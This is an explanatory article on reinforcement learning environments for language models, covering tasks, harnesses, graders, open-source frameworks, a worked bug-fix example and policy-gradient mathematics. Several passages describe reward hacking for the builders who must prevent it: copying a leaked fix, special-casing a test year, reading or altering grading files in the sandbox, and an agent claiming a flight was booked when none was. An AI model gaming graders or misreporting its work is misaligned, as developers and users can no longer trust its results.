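# Reinforcement learning environments for language models: tasks, harnesses and graders

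## What a reinforcement learning environment is

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The environment is the world in which the program acts, together with the source of the score. Researchers long used video games, board games and simulated robots as environments. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now build them out of mathematics problems, software projects, websites and office applications. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They call such environments central to how the leading laboratories train their models.

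### The policy and the training loop

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 95 per cent and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

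In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to language models, where the actions are mostly tokens. The policy is then the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token, and changing its weights changes the policy. Because each token is sampled from these probabilities, the same model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Training depends on that variation because it compares good attempts with bad ones.

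Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairing software. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a repository (a project's code and the record of its past versions) set to a version that fails some of the project's tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and checks the result. The task consists of an instruction to repair the bug and a starting state, which is that version of the code.

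The model can only produce text, so a program called the harness runs commands for it. The harness first sends the model the instruction. When the model's output contains a command, such as one to open a file, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model may look through several files, change some lines and run the tests this way, until it signals that it has finished or reaches its turn limit. This whole attempt is called a rollout. Another program, the grader, then runs the project's tests on the resulting code and gives the rollout a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise.

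The training software collects several rollouts of the same task, each from a fresh copy of the code, and compares their rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in successful rollouts more probable and those in failed rollouts less probable, and repeats the process with the updated model on further tasks. Barber and Denain point out that the model learns nothing from the comparison if every rollout earns the same score. Nobody shows the model how to repair the bug, and nobody has to read its attempts, since the software uses only the grader's score to tell good attempts from bad ones.

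### The parts and their names

In the full sense, a reinforcement learning environment consists of the task, the harness, the grader and any files, applications or websites the model acts on, but not the model itself. *Environments*, a page in the documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Gym software, defines it the same way, with four components: a dataset of tasks, a harness, a "verifier" (the word many papers use for the grader) and the state that changes as the model acts.

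According to NVIDIA, the harness calls the model repeatedly, runs its tool calls, manages its context (the text the model receives at each step) and determines when the attempt ends. Some harnesses are little more than a loop, while others, such as Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, add planning and memory. A model and its harness together make up an agent, so two agents with the same model can behave differently if their harnesses differ.

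Each attempt has to start from a clean state. If one rollout left half-repaired code behind for the next, the next rollout's reward would no longer reflect only what the model did in that rollout. Developers therefore often run every attempt in its own container, a packaged copy of an operating system with its files. A container that also cuts the model's actions off from other machines serves as a sandbox, an isolated system where a bad command does no harm outside. Most mathematics problems need none of this, because the model just receives a question and returns an answer.

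At the end of a rollout, the grader assigns a reward, typically a number between 0 and 1. It may compare an answer with a stored one, run tests or inspect an application's database. It may also be a second language model, called an LLM judge, which often scores against a rubric (a written list of criteria). The reward can depend on what the grader examines. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world after the attempt. A flight-booking agent can end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that read only the final message would reward this failed attempt.

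Anthropic wrote that guide for evaluations, which measure a model without changing it, but evaluations have the same parts as reinforcement learning environments. NVIDIA states that scores from the same grader can serve as a benchmark result or as the reward that drives training. Terms vary between documents. Anthropic's guide uses "trial" for what reinforcement learning researchers call a rollout, and "scaffold" is another word for the harness.

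"Environment" is the least settled term. Barber and Denain use it to mean the actions available to the model and the surroundings that determine their effects, and they count the grader as part of the task. Classical reinforcement learning includes the reward function in the environment, as does the formal definition by Li and colleagues, which lists seven elements: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the reward function, the possible observations, the rule that produces them, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

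People also disagree about what counts as one environment. Some use the word for a single container with one task, and others for a whole collection of containers and tasks. A copy of a spreadsheet application may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one, because setting up another repository takes little work. A company's count of its environments is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it counts them, since a spreadsheet copy with 300 tasks could be counted as one environment or as 300.

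### Three ways to train a model after pretraining

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) notes that this optimises the model to continue text like its training data, not to follow instructions. Three methods dominate the further training that teaches it to follow instructions, and they differ in what people have to supply. The question "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408, can illustrate the differences.

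Supervised fine-tuning needs an example to imitate. If someone writes out "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408", training raises the probability of each token in that text. It uses no score and weights every token equally, though Wang and colleagues remark that the choice of examples works as an implicit reward. The method requires a person or another model that can already produce a good answer.

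Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs people who can tell a better answer from a worse one. The model writes several answers to a prompt such as 17 × 24, and a person ranks them. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such rankings to score any answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, then ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. If the scores of two answers differ by *d*, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). For example, scores of 1.2 and −0.3 differ by 1.5, which gives a chance of about 82 per cent.

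InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, since the reward model supplied the score. Ouyang and colleagues call this set-up a "bandit environment", after the slot machine, in which each episode ends after one prompt, one response and one reward. So RLHF has an environment too, but one with no tools and no second turn. Its weak point is the reward, because the reward model only estimates what people like the contractors would prefer, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The reward model doesn't check the multiplication, so a confident, well-written answer of 418 could in principle outscore a clumsy 408. Ouyang and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned starting model, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

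Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs the question, the correct answer (408) and a few lines of code. The model can show any working, and the grader extracts the final number and returns 1 if it is 408 and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to write a solution or rank responses, so the same code can score a million attempts. Wang and colleagues call this a stronger training signal than human preference in domains such as mathematics and code, where correctness can be checked objectively.

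The reward is a strong signal only of what the grader checks. If a model works out 17 × 24 by writing "17 × 20 = 330, 17 × 4 = 78, total 408", it earns the full reward because its two errors cancel. If it multiplies correctly but answers "four hundred and eight", it earns nothing from a grader that accepts only digits.

RLVR also leaves out much of what people want from a language model. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the prompts users had sent to OpenAI, while classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent. One of their example prompts is for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal, and there is no stored answer to compare such a story with. This limitation is one reason developers tend to combine the methods instead of choosing one.

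### From games to language models

The loop is older than its use on language models. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) presented a software library that put Atari games, the board game Go, simulated robots and small exercises such as adding long numbers behind a common interface. A researcher's program called one function to start an episode and another to take a step. Each step returned an observation, a reward and a flag that showed whether the episode was over. Brockman and colleagues called each task an "environment" and chose to supply only environments, leaving the agent to the user. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym takes its name from this tradition.

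Most things people want done don't come with a score, as games do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the environment's reward with one learned from human judgements. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which the simulated robot or game player did better. A reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained against it. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Five years later, InstructGPT applied the same idea to a broad range of written instructions.

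Barber and Denain date the current wave of environment building to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the model that September. It reported that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to make better use of its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. On a qualifying examination for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved an average of 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt each, against 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose both with more computation in training and with more time to think per question. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the announcement did not describe the tasks or the graders, so readers cannot tell from the comparison with GPT-4o how much of the gain came from the environments.

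The paper on Tülu 3, a family of openly published models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, introduced the name RLVR the same year. The Tülu researchers trained with supervised fine-tuning, then with a method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then with reinforcement learning on checkable results, which they called RLVR.

Christiano and colleagues warned that a simple reward function for a task such as cleaning a table will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying the people who wrote it. The same problem arises when an automatic check replaces a person. In the repository example, the developer wants the bug fixed, but the grader measures whether the tests pass. A model might find the fix in a later version of the code, left in the repository by mistake, and copy it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the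 designer did not intend, without doing the task.

A grader can also reject a solution that serves the designer's intention. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem in a public benchmark, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. If this had happened in training, the update would have made the better solution less likely. When an automatic score stands in for the designer's intention, a model may learn the intended skill, or it may learn to produce whatever the grader accepts.

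## How a task, a harness and a grader are built: published code and documentation

Several groups publish the software they use to build environments, so anyone can read what a model receives, what it can do and what earns a reward. *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 post by the AI training infrastructure company Prime Intellect, lists about 365,000 tasks that the company's open-source software can run. About 198,000 involve software engineering, 137,600 involve web research and 28,600 involve work on a command line. Most of the software engineering tasks follow the same design, which a small invented example can show from start to finish.

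### An illustration: the date parser

A Python library might have a function, `parse_date`, that turns text like "2024-03-05" into a date and raises an error if the date doesn't exist. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years that aren't divisible by 400. The programmer forgot that century years divisible by 400 are leap years, so the function rejects 29 February 2000, which is a real date.

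A maintainer later fixed this in a commit (a saved version of the code) and added two tests, one for 29 February 2000 and one for 29 February 2400. To turn this history into a task, a builder takes the commit just before the fix as the starting state. In that version, the two new tests fail and the library's 40 older tests pass, including one checking that `parse_date` accepts 29 February 2024 and two checking that it rejects 29 February in 1900 and in 2023. The builder leaves the fix and the two new tests out of the model's copy and saves them for later.

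Harbor's *Task Structure*, part of the documentation for an open-source framework that grew out of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, gives a folder layout into which all this fits:

```
date-parser/
├── instruction.md           the text the model receives
├── task.toml                time limits, memory, internet access
├── environment/Dockerfile   recipe for the container, with the starting commit
├── solution/solve.sh        applies the maintainer's repair
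└── tests/test.sh            runs the 42 tests and writes the reward to a file
```

The instruction reads: "`parse_date('2000-02-29')` raises an error although the date is valid. Fix the bug and leave the function's other behaviour as it is." The harness offers two tools, a shell that runs commands in the container and an editor that replaces one passage of a file with another. It allows 30 turns, each consisting of one output from the model and the tool call in it. A rollout might go like this:

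| Turn | Tool call | Result added to the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shell: `grep -rn "def parse_date" src` | `src/dates/parser.py:21` |
| 2 | shell: `cat src/dates/parser.py` | the file, where a helper function `_is_leap` returns `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` |
| 3 | shell: a one-line program that calls `parse_date('2000-02-29')` | `ValueError: day out of range` |
| 4 | editor: change the condition to `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | `file saved` |
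| 5 | shell: the one-line program again | `2000-02-29` |
| 6 | shell: `pytest -q` | `40 passed` |

The model then writes a closing message with no tool call, and the harness ends the attempt. The software copies the two withheld tests into the container only after the attempt ends. The grader runs all 42 tests and gives a reward of 1 if both tests that failed before now pass and all 40 that passed before still pass, and 0 otherwise. Here all 42 pass, so the reward is 1.

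Suppose another rollout makes `_is_leap` return "true" for every year. The two new tests pass, but `parse_date` now accepts 29 February in 1900 and 2023, so two older tests fail and the reward is 0. Without the older tests, this rollout would have earned the same reward as the correct repair.

### Where tasks come from

Like the date parser task, many real tasks come from a project's history. Builders search for merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the maintainers accepted, and keep those that come with tests. SWE-rebench-V2, a collection from the company Nebius, holds 32,079 such tasks in 20 programming languages. For each task of this type, Prime Intellect stores the starting commit, the withheld tests and the reference repair, as in the example. The tasks are problems that programmers really had, but a model with internet access could find the published repair by following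 a reference to a GitHub issue or pull request in the problem statement. Prime Intellect removed these references from its version of SWE-rebench-V2.

In procedural generation, a program writes both the question and the answer, so the method needs no history. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1*, which introduces the current version of the company's environment library, includes a short sample that produces 100 addition questions, from "What is 0 + 0?" to "What is 99 + 99?", and stores each sum. SWE-smith, a collection from researchers at Stanford and Princeton, applies a related idea to software. The researchers put bugs into working repositories and kept the tests that caught them. This produced 88,130 tasks in eight languages, but an inserted bug may not resemble the mistakes programmers make.

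People also write tasks by hand, which takes far more labour per task. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 command-line tasks, each with its own container, tests and human-written solution. Makers of larger training sets use it as a benchmark when they report results.

Language models can do much of the same writing. For Terminal-Lego, a team at Huawei and the University of Hong Kong used models to turn questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks, and kept about 13,800 that passed checks inside a container. Tencent's Hy Frontier Team describes a pipeline for desktop software tasks in *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on a model that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Given an instruction, a language model identifies the documents or spreadsheets the task needs and writes code to create them. The team found that generated files tend to be shorter and more alike than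 real ones and may contain placeholders, which makes tasks unrealistically easy. The pipeline therefore uses real documents when it can find suitable ones and generates files only when it cannot.

The wording of the instruction is also part of the task and can greatly change its difficulty. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), written by the maintainers of the OpenEnv framework, cites a set of calendar tasks from the company Turing. Models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time when the instruction gave each calendar's exact identifier, and about 40 per cent when it described the calendar in ordinary language.

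All these environments run on ordinary code. Li and colleagues contrast them with environments in which a neural network predicts what the agent would observe next, such as the next screen or piece of text. A network can produce situations that nobody programmed, but it is less reliable than code. For synthetic environments in general, Li and colleagues report established methods for checking correctness, but much less research on measuring diversity, complexity or fidelity to the real world.

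Every task has to start from the same state each time it is run. In the date-parser example, a container image (a stored snapshot from which identical containers can start) fixes the code and the versions of Python and its libraries, but nothing outside the container. If a test fetches a web page, a rollout can fail because the page changed. Prime Intellect lists tests that depend on the network among the common defects in published tasks. The UI-Mate team varies wallpapers, window layouts and application settings when it builds its environments so that the model doesn't come to depend on one screen arrangement, but each finished task still has a fixed initial state.

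### Inside the harness

To call tools, a model needs a description of them in its context, known as a schema. A schema for the shell might give the name `run_shell`, the description "Run a command in the repository and return its output", and one argument, `command`, which must be text. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how the company's training library, TRL, writes schemas automatically. TRL turns each public function in the environment's code into a tool and takes the description from the programmer's comments and argument types. Hugging Face recommends specific names such as `guess(word)` over a generic `step(action)`, because a model needs meaningful names and descriptions to learn tool calling. If a tool raises an error, TRL returns the error message to the model as the result, and the rollout continues.

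The same task can run with different tools. In Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, the basic harness has a single shell tool that keeps nothing in memory between calls. Another keeps a Python session open, so a table loaded in one call is still there in the next, and a third has six shell tools and four for taking notes. UI-Mate's harness, which has no shell, sends the model a screenshot. The model may answer with several mouse and keyboard actions, which run one after another before the next screenshot.

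Each result makes the context longer, and a model can only take in a limited amount of text. TRL counts the model's own tokens and the tool results against one limit, so printing a long file leaves less room for repairing it. UI-Mate's harness keeps only a fixed number of recent responses in the context. Some coding harnesses use compaction. When the text reaches a set length, the harness prompts the model for a summary and starts a new context with the summary in place of the full history. According to Prime Intellect, this complicates training because the rollout is no longer one continuous text. Its library stores such a rollout as several branches and treats each branch as a separate training sample, so it can train on rollouts longer than the model's context window.

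If the model doesn't end an attempt itself, the attempt stops when it reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time. Hugging Face's sample code for Harbor allows 25 rounds of tool calls, and a sample configuration in Harbor's documentation gives the agent 120 seconds. These limits affect the reward. If the date-parser harness allowed only three turns, the rollout in the table would end just before the edit and earn 0, the same as a rollout in which the model misunderstood the bug.

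A harness used for training must also let the software record the exact tokens the model produced and the probability it gave to each, because these are needed to update the weights. Hugging Face therefore supports only harnesses whose loop is controlled by its training library. An agent installed inside the container and connected to some other model would produce a transcript without probabilities, and the model being trained would never run. Prime Intellect solves this by placing a server between the harness and the model, which forwards each request and records the tokens and probabilities. This allows a finished product, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex, to act as the harness during training.

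### Four ways to grade

For a task with a short, definite answer, such as a multiplication, a grader can compare the model's answer with a stored one. Prime Intellect's addition sample requires an exact match, so even "7 + 7 = 14" earns 0. NVIDIA describes more lenient comparisons in its NeMo Gym, including one that ignores capitalization and extra spaces and another that reads both answers as numbers and accepts a small difference. These comparisons accept some correct answers that an exact match would reject, but a tolerance that is too wide will also accept wrong ones.

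Tests are a good way to grade tasks that produce a program. In Harbor's format, the test script can be a few lines that run the tests and write 1 to a file if they pass or 0 if they fail. Harbor then reads the file. The tests check what the code does, so a fix can pass even if it looks quite different from the maintainer's.

When a task involves changing something in an application, such as booking a flight, the grader can inspect the final state. The UI-Mate team notes that the relevant state may be in a document, an application's settings, a database or the operating system, so the builder has to give the grader access to it. Hugging Face advises builders to check the outcome and not require a particular sequence of actions, so the model can find its own method.

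Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a coding agent rebuild 149 websites from screenshots because public websites don't let outsiders query their databases. Each copy has its own code and database, and a programming interface through which other programs can query the data. A language model then wrote about 50 tasks per site, 7,400 in all, each with a short program that works out the answer. One task, on a copy of an apartment-rental site, is to sort the listings for Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum monthly rent of the cheapest. The program requests the same sorted list through the programming interface and takes the first entry, Reed-Hill Apartments. If the query fails, the task is faulty; otherwise, the result becomes the basis for the grader, which checks whether the agent's answer includes that name.

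This grader always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but the verdict can be wrong. Four graduate students checked a small sample of tasks and judged the verdict correct in 76 per cent of cases. Most of the errors came from resetting the site. The code that filled the database drew its data at random, and some resets didn't preserve the random seed, the number that makes a random sequence repeatable. The site could then hold different listings from those used to compute the stored answer, so an agent that correctly reported the cheapest apartment would fail. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the answer program detects and corrects such errors.

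Some environments use a language model to score results that no simple program can judge, such as an answer with many acceptable phrasings. NVIDIA explains that in NeMo Gym, the grading function sends the result to an LLM judge, searches the judge's reply for a fixed verdict label and converts the label into a number. Most of the web-research collections in Prime Intellect's list use a judge to decide whether an answer matches a stored one. When a judge is used, the reward also depends on the judge's prompt and its mistakes.

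### All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit

The date-parser grader gives 1 or 0. A builder who prefers to give partial credit for a nearly correct repair could score only the two new tests and give 0 if any old test fails. A change that handles the year 2000 but not 2400 would then get 0.5. Scoring by the share of all tests passed would work badly here. A rollout that changes nothing passes 40 of 42 tests and would get 0.95. The rollout that treated every year as a leap year would get the same score, because it passes both new tests and 38 old ones.

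Partial credit can help when a task is so hard that every rollout in a group would otherwise earn 0, leaving the training software no differences in score to compare. Some collections have it built in, such as WideSeek, a web-research set whose tasks require a whole table and whose grader scores individual cells. Harbor lets a test script report several numbers, such as accuracy and running time.

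In experiments with the word game Wordle and with Sudoku, Hugging Face found that all-or-nothing rewards gave a cleaner training signal than partial credit. This may not carry over to long tasks in which complete success is rare. Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an environment for drawing a pelican on a bicycle, where checks on the picture's structure rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. The developers added a judge that assessed the picture visually, but its scores gave that model too little useful signal to learn from.

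A zero can also be misleading when the grading software fails. Sergio Paniego, an OpenEnv maintainer, trained a model to paint watercolours with code and found that a picture scored 0 whenever the drawing program ran out of time or the scoring service was unavailable. Training on those scores would have made the tokens behind good paintings less probable. He changed the code to return no score in such cases and excluded those rollouts from the comparison.

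### Testing the grader before training

Before training on a task, a builder can check that its parts fit together. *UI-Mate* states the minimum as two equations. If *R* is the grader, *E*₀ the starting state and *E*\* a reference state in which the task is complete, then

*R*(*E*₀) = 0 and *R*(*E*\*) = 1.

For the date parser, the grader must return 0 on the untouched starting commit and 1 after the maintainer's fix is applied. If the starting commit scores 1, a model can earn the reward by doing nothing. If the fixed code scores 0, the container may be broken, or a test may rely on a website that no longer exists. Harbor's documentation describes an "Oracle agent" that runs the reference solution to check this, although the format doesn't require a task to include a solution.

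Many published tasks fail this check. Prime Intellect ran both halves of the check on several collections and repeated failed runs of the reference solution up to ten times, to tell unreliable tests from broken ones. In the Multi-SWE training set, 2,232 of 4,703 tasks passed, and in Scale-SWE, 17,202 of 20,181 did. Only 56 of the 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym failed, mostly because some tests depended on the network or on precise timing. The company also publishes the excluded tasks so that others can examine its decisions.

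Passing the check doesn't prove that the grader captures the instruction, because the check covers only the starting commit and the maintainer's repair, two of the many states in which a rollout can end. Suppose the maintainer had added a test for the year 2000 but none for 2400. A model could add `or year == 2000` to the condition and pass every test, although the function would still reject 29 February in all other years divisible by 400, such as 2400. The grader would pass the check by returning 0 on the starting commit and 1 on the maintainer's repair, but it would also return 1 on the model's incomplete repair.

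Running the maintainer's repair can't reveal that a grader is too strict, because the tests were written to fit that repair. Suppose one of the new tests calls the helper function `_is_leap` by name. A model that deletes the helper and uses the leap-year function from Python's standard library has fixed the bug, but the test fails because `_is_leap` no longer exists. Prime Intellect reports that tests from real pull requests often depend on such details, including the exact wording of an error message.

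The UI-Mate team calls this kind of gap a "semantic blind spot" that the reference solution and the grader can share. To try to prevent it, the team's pipeline has one model build the starting and reference states and another write the grader from the task description, without information about how the first model reached the reference state. A later stage adds hard negatives, which are plausible but wrong results that the grader should reject, and alternative positives, which are correct results reached differently that it should accept. For the date parser, the special case for the year 2000 would be a hard negative, and the version that uses the standard library would be an alternative positive. If the grader gets either one wrong, the pipeline tries to repair the task and reruns all the checks. These cases test the grader on more than the starting and reference states, but the pipeline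 can still miss a shortcut that none of them includes.

Builders also have to keep the grading material away from the model. In Prime Intellect's current set-up, the grader runs in the same sandbox where the model worked, so the model can read any test file left there. R2E-Gym's original containers included the grading tests in readable form, and Multi-SWE's included the grading scripts. Prime Intellect removes such files and restores them only for scoring, but calls this a mitigation and not a guarantee, since a model might still alter something else the grader relies on. The company plans to move grading to a separate sandbox. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains that the newer folder format was designed to stop builders from accidentally copying tests into the container image, which was a common mistake under the old format.

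### How four packages divide the work

Prime Intellect's verifiers, NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, Harbor and OpenEnv all cover the same ground but draw the boundaries in different places.

| | Task | Harness | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| verifiers | an object in a "taskset", with its data, tools and scoring | a separate, exchangeable program | a reward function attached to the task |
| NeMo Gym | a row in a data file, or a Harbor folder | an "agent server" | a function on a "resources server", or the Harbor folder's own tests |
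| Harbor | a folder of files | a separate agent program, inside or outside the container | a test script that writes a number to a file |
| OpenEnv | an environment server that starts episodes and carries out actions | supplied by the user or the training library | code in the environment, which returns a reward with its observations |

OpenEnv's interface is the closest to OpenAI Gym's, with `reset()` to begin an episode and `step()` to submit an action. This suits games and other tasks that can be scored along the way. Harbor's basic format scores the finished work once, although a builder can split a task into steps with their own tests. NVIDIA's *Build Verifiers* describes two types of NeMo Gym server, one that scores a rollout at the end and another that scores each step.

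NeMo Gym runs its components as separate web servers. NVIDIA's *Architecture* explains that this lets a harness and a grader use conflicting versions of the same library, and lets a slow grader have more processes without any change to the rest. In the newer set-up, a coordinating server prepares the task, starts the agent, closes the agent's session, calls the grader and cleans up, in that order. The agent does not control when grading happens, and a developer can switch harnesses through a configuration file.

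The word "environment" has several meanings even among these four packages. In Harbor, it means the container in which the agent works. In the current verifiers documentation, according to Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub*, it means the control flow between agents, meaning how many work on a task, in what order, and how their results are judged. Both meanings are narrower than NVIDIA's definition.

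The packages can increasingly use one another's tasks. Verifiers can load a Harbor collection with a few lines of code and has early support for NeMo Gym and OpenEnv. NeMo Gym runs Harbor folders, and TRL works with both Harbor and OpenEnv. A Harbor task consists of text files, a container recipe and a script, and according to Harbor's *Overview*, it doesn't depend on the Harbor software. Another framework needs only to start the container, run an agent in it and read a number from a file.

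### Evaluation, training and examples to imitate

Developers can use the same package for evaluation, reinforcement learning and generating examples for supervised fine-tuning, because all three begin with a model attempting tasks and a grader scoring the results. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the date-parser task and five succeed. For an evaluation, the developer records a success rate of 62.5 per cent and leaves the model unchanged. For reinforcement learning, the training software uses all eight scores to adjust the weights. For supervised fine-tuning, the developer discards the three failures and trains a model to imitate the five successes, a method called rejection sampling.

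Chae and colleagues used their recreated websites in this last way, and the UI-Mate team used its pipeline first for imitation learning and then for reinforcement learning. The software needs only small changes between uses. For example, Prime Intellect's intermediate server passes requests through unaltered during evaluation, and during training it also records tokens and probabilities. Training and evaluation should use different tasks, however, because a model's high score on tasks it has trained on is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Chae and colleagues therefore excluded from the training set any website that appeared in their test benchmarks.

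Code and documentation are good evidence of how an environment works. A reader of the date-parser folder can see what earns the reward and even find the loophole for the year 2000, but can't tell whether a model would discover that loophole in training or learn anything that helps with other bugs. Results can also vary between models in the same environment. When Hugging Face trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to play Wordle, the model repeated fewer guesses and got more right but still couldn't win consistently, whereas a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, could. Chae and colleagues had to run an experiment to find out whether their websites were useful for training. After fine-tuning on successful rollouts, Qwen3-4B completed 13.9 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark of other websites, up from 7.9 per cent.

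## How scored attempts change the model: the theory

The grader returns one number per rollout, and the training software uses those numbers to update billions of weights. A short derivation shows how this works and why a model learns nothing from a task that is far too hard.

### From expected reward to an update

The goal is to raise the model's expected reward. This is the average reward over every rollout the model might produce, with likelier rollouts counting for more:

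*J* = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*)

Here *y* runs over all possible rollouts, π(*y*) is the probability that the model produces *y*, and *R*(*y*) is the reward the grader gives it. If every reward is either 0 or 1, *J* is the model's chance of success. A model that repairs the date parser in a quarter of its rollouts has an expected reward of 0.25 on that task.

To raise *J*, the software needs its gradient, ∇*J*. This is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which *J* would rise if that weight grew slightly. The software then moves all the weights a small step in that direction. It can't compute the gradient from the sum directly, because there are far too many possible rollouts to list. Wang and colleagues derive the usual way around this, which uses a fact from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π. Changing the weights changes π(*y*) but not *R*(*y*), since the grader would give the same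 repaired file the same score whichever model wrote it. Substituting gives the policy gradient:

∇*J* = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)

Every term again contains π(*y*), so the sum is an average over the model's own rollouts, and the software can estimate it from a sample. For each sampled rollout, the software computes the weight changes that would make it more probable and multiplies them by the reward. It then averages the results over the sample.

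*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses a model with a single weight θ, small enough to check the policy gradient formula by hand. Let θ set the probability of writing the right repair instead of a wrong one, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and let *p* be 0.25. The slope of the log-probability is 1 − *p* = 0.75 for the right repair and −*p* = −0.25 for the wrong one. With a reward of 1 for the right repair and 0 for the wrong one, the policy gradient is 0.25 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0 × (−0.25) = 0.1875. Differentiating the expected reward, *p*, directly gives *p*(1 − *p*), also 0.1875.

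The calculation used the grader's scores but not the grader's slope, so the grader can be any program. One grader in *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's answer for the smallest total along a route through a grid of numbers. It extracts the number between two tags in the response, computes the true minimum and compares them. The minimum for the paper's sample grid is 24, so an answer of 24 scores 1, while 25 and 5,000 both score 0. This reward is flat except for one jump, so a method that relied on its slope to improve the answer would get nothing from it. The policy gradient needs slopes only for the model's own token probabilities, which the software can always compute.

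A rollout also contains text the model didn't write. In the date-parser example, the model wrote `pytest -q` and the container returned `40 passed`. The probability of the rollout is the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Li and colleagues define the environment's probabilities separately from the policy. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on the weights, so their gradient is zero. In practice, the software applies a mask that removes tool output from the calculation. Without the mask, a successful rollout would train the model to write `40 passed` itself.

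In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start some attempts partway through a saved rollout. They mask the replayed tokens because the current model didn't generate them in this attempt.

### Baselines and the group-relative advantage

The estimate is right on average, but a small sample can be far off. If a grader awards 11 for a pass and 10 for a failure, the best behaviour is the same as before, but every sampled rollout now gets a large positive reward. In the one-weight model, a single rollout gives an estimate of either +8.25 or −2.5, while the true slope is still 0.1875. The software would need a great many rollouts to detect the effect of the one-point difference between a pass and a failure.

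Subtracting a baseline from every reward solves this. If the baseline is the expected reward, here 10.25, the two possible estimates become 0.5625 for a pass and 0.0625 for a failure, and their average is still 0.1875. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1. A weight change that makes some rollouts more likely makes others less likely, so the average of ∇log π is zero, and subtracting a constant multiple of it changes nothing. This argument requires that the baseline not depend on the rollout whose reward it is subtracted from.

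Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, takes its baseline from the group. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ from one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the date-parser task and two pass. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. With *k* passes in a group of *G*, the standard deviation is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, which here is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage as its multiplier.

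The group mean includes the reward it is subtracted from, which breaks the condition on baselines. Bay and Yearick show that this matters little. Subtracting the group mean gives exactly (*G* − 1)/*G* times the result of subtracting the mean reward of the other rollouts. For eight rollouts the factor is 7/8, and a slightly larger step size cancels it.

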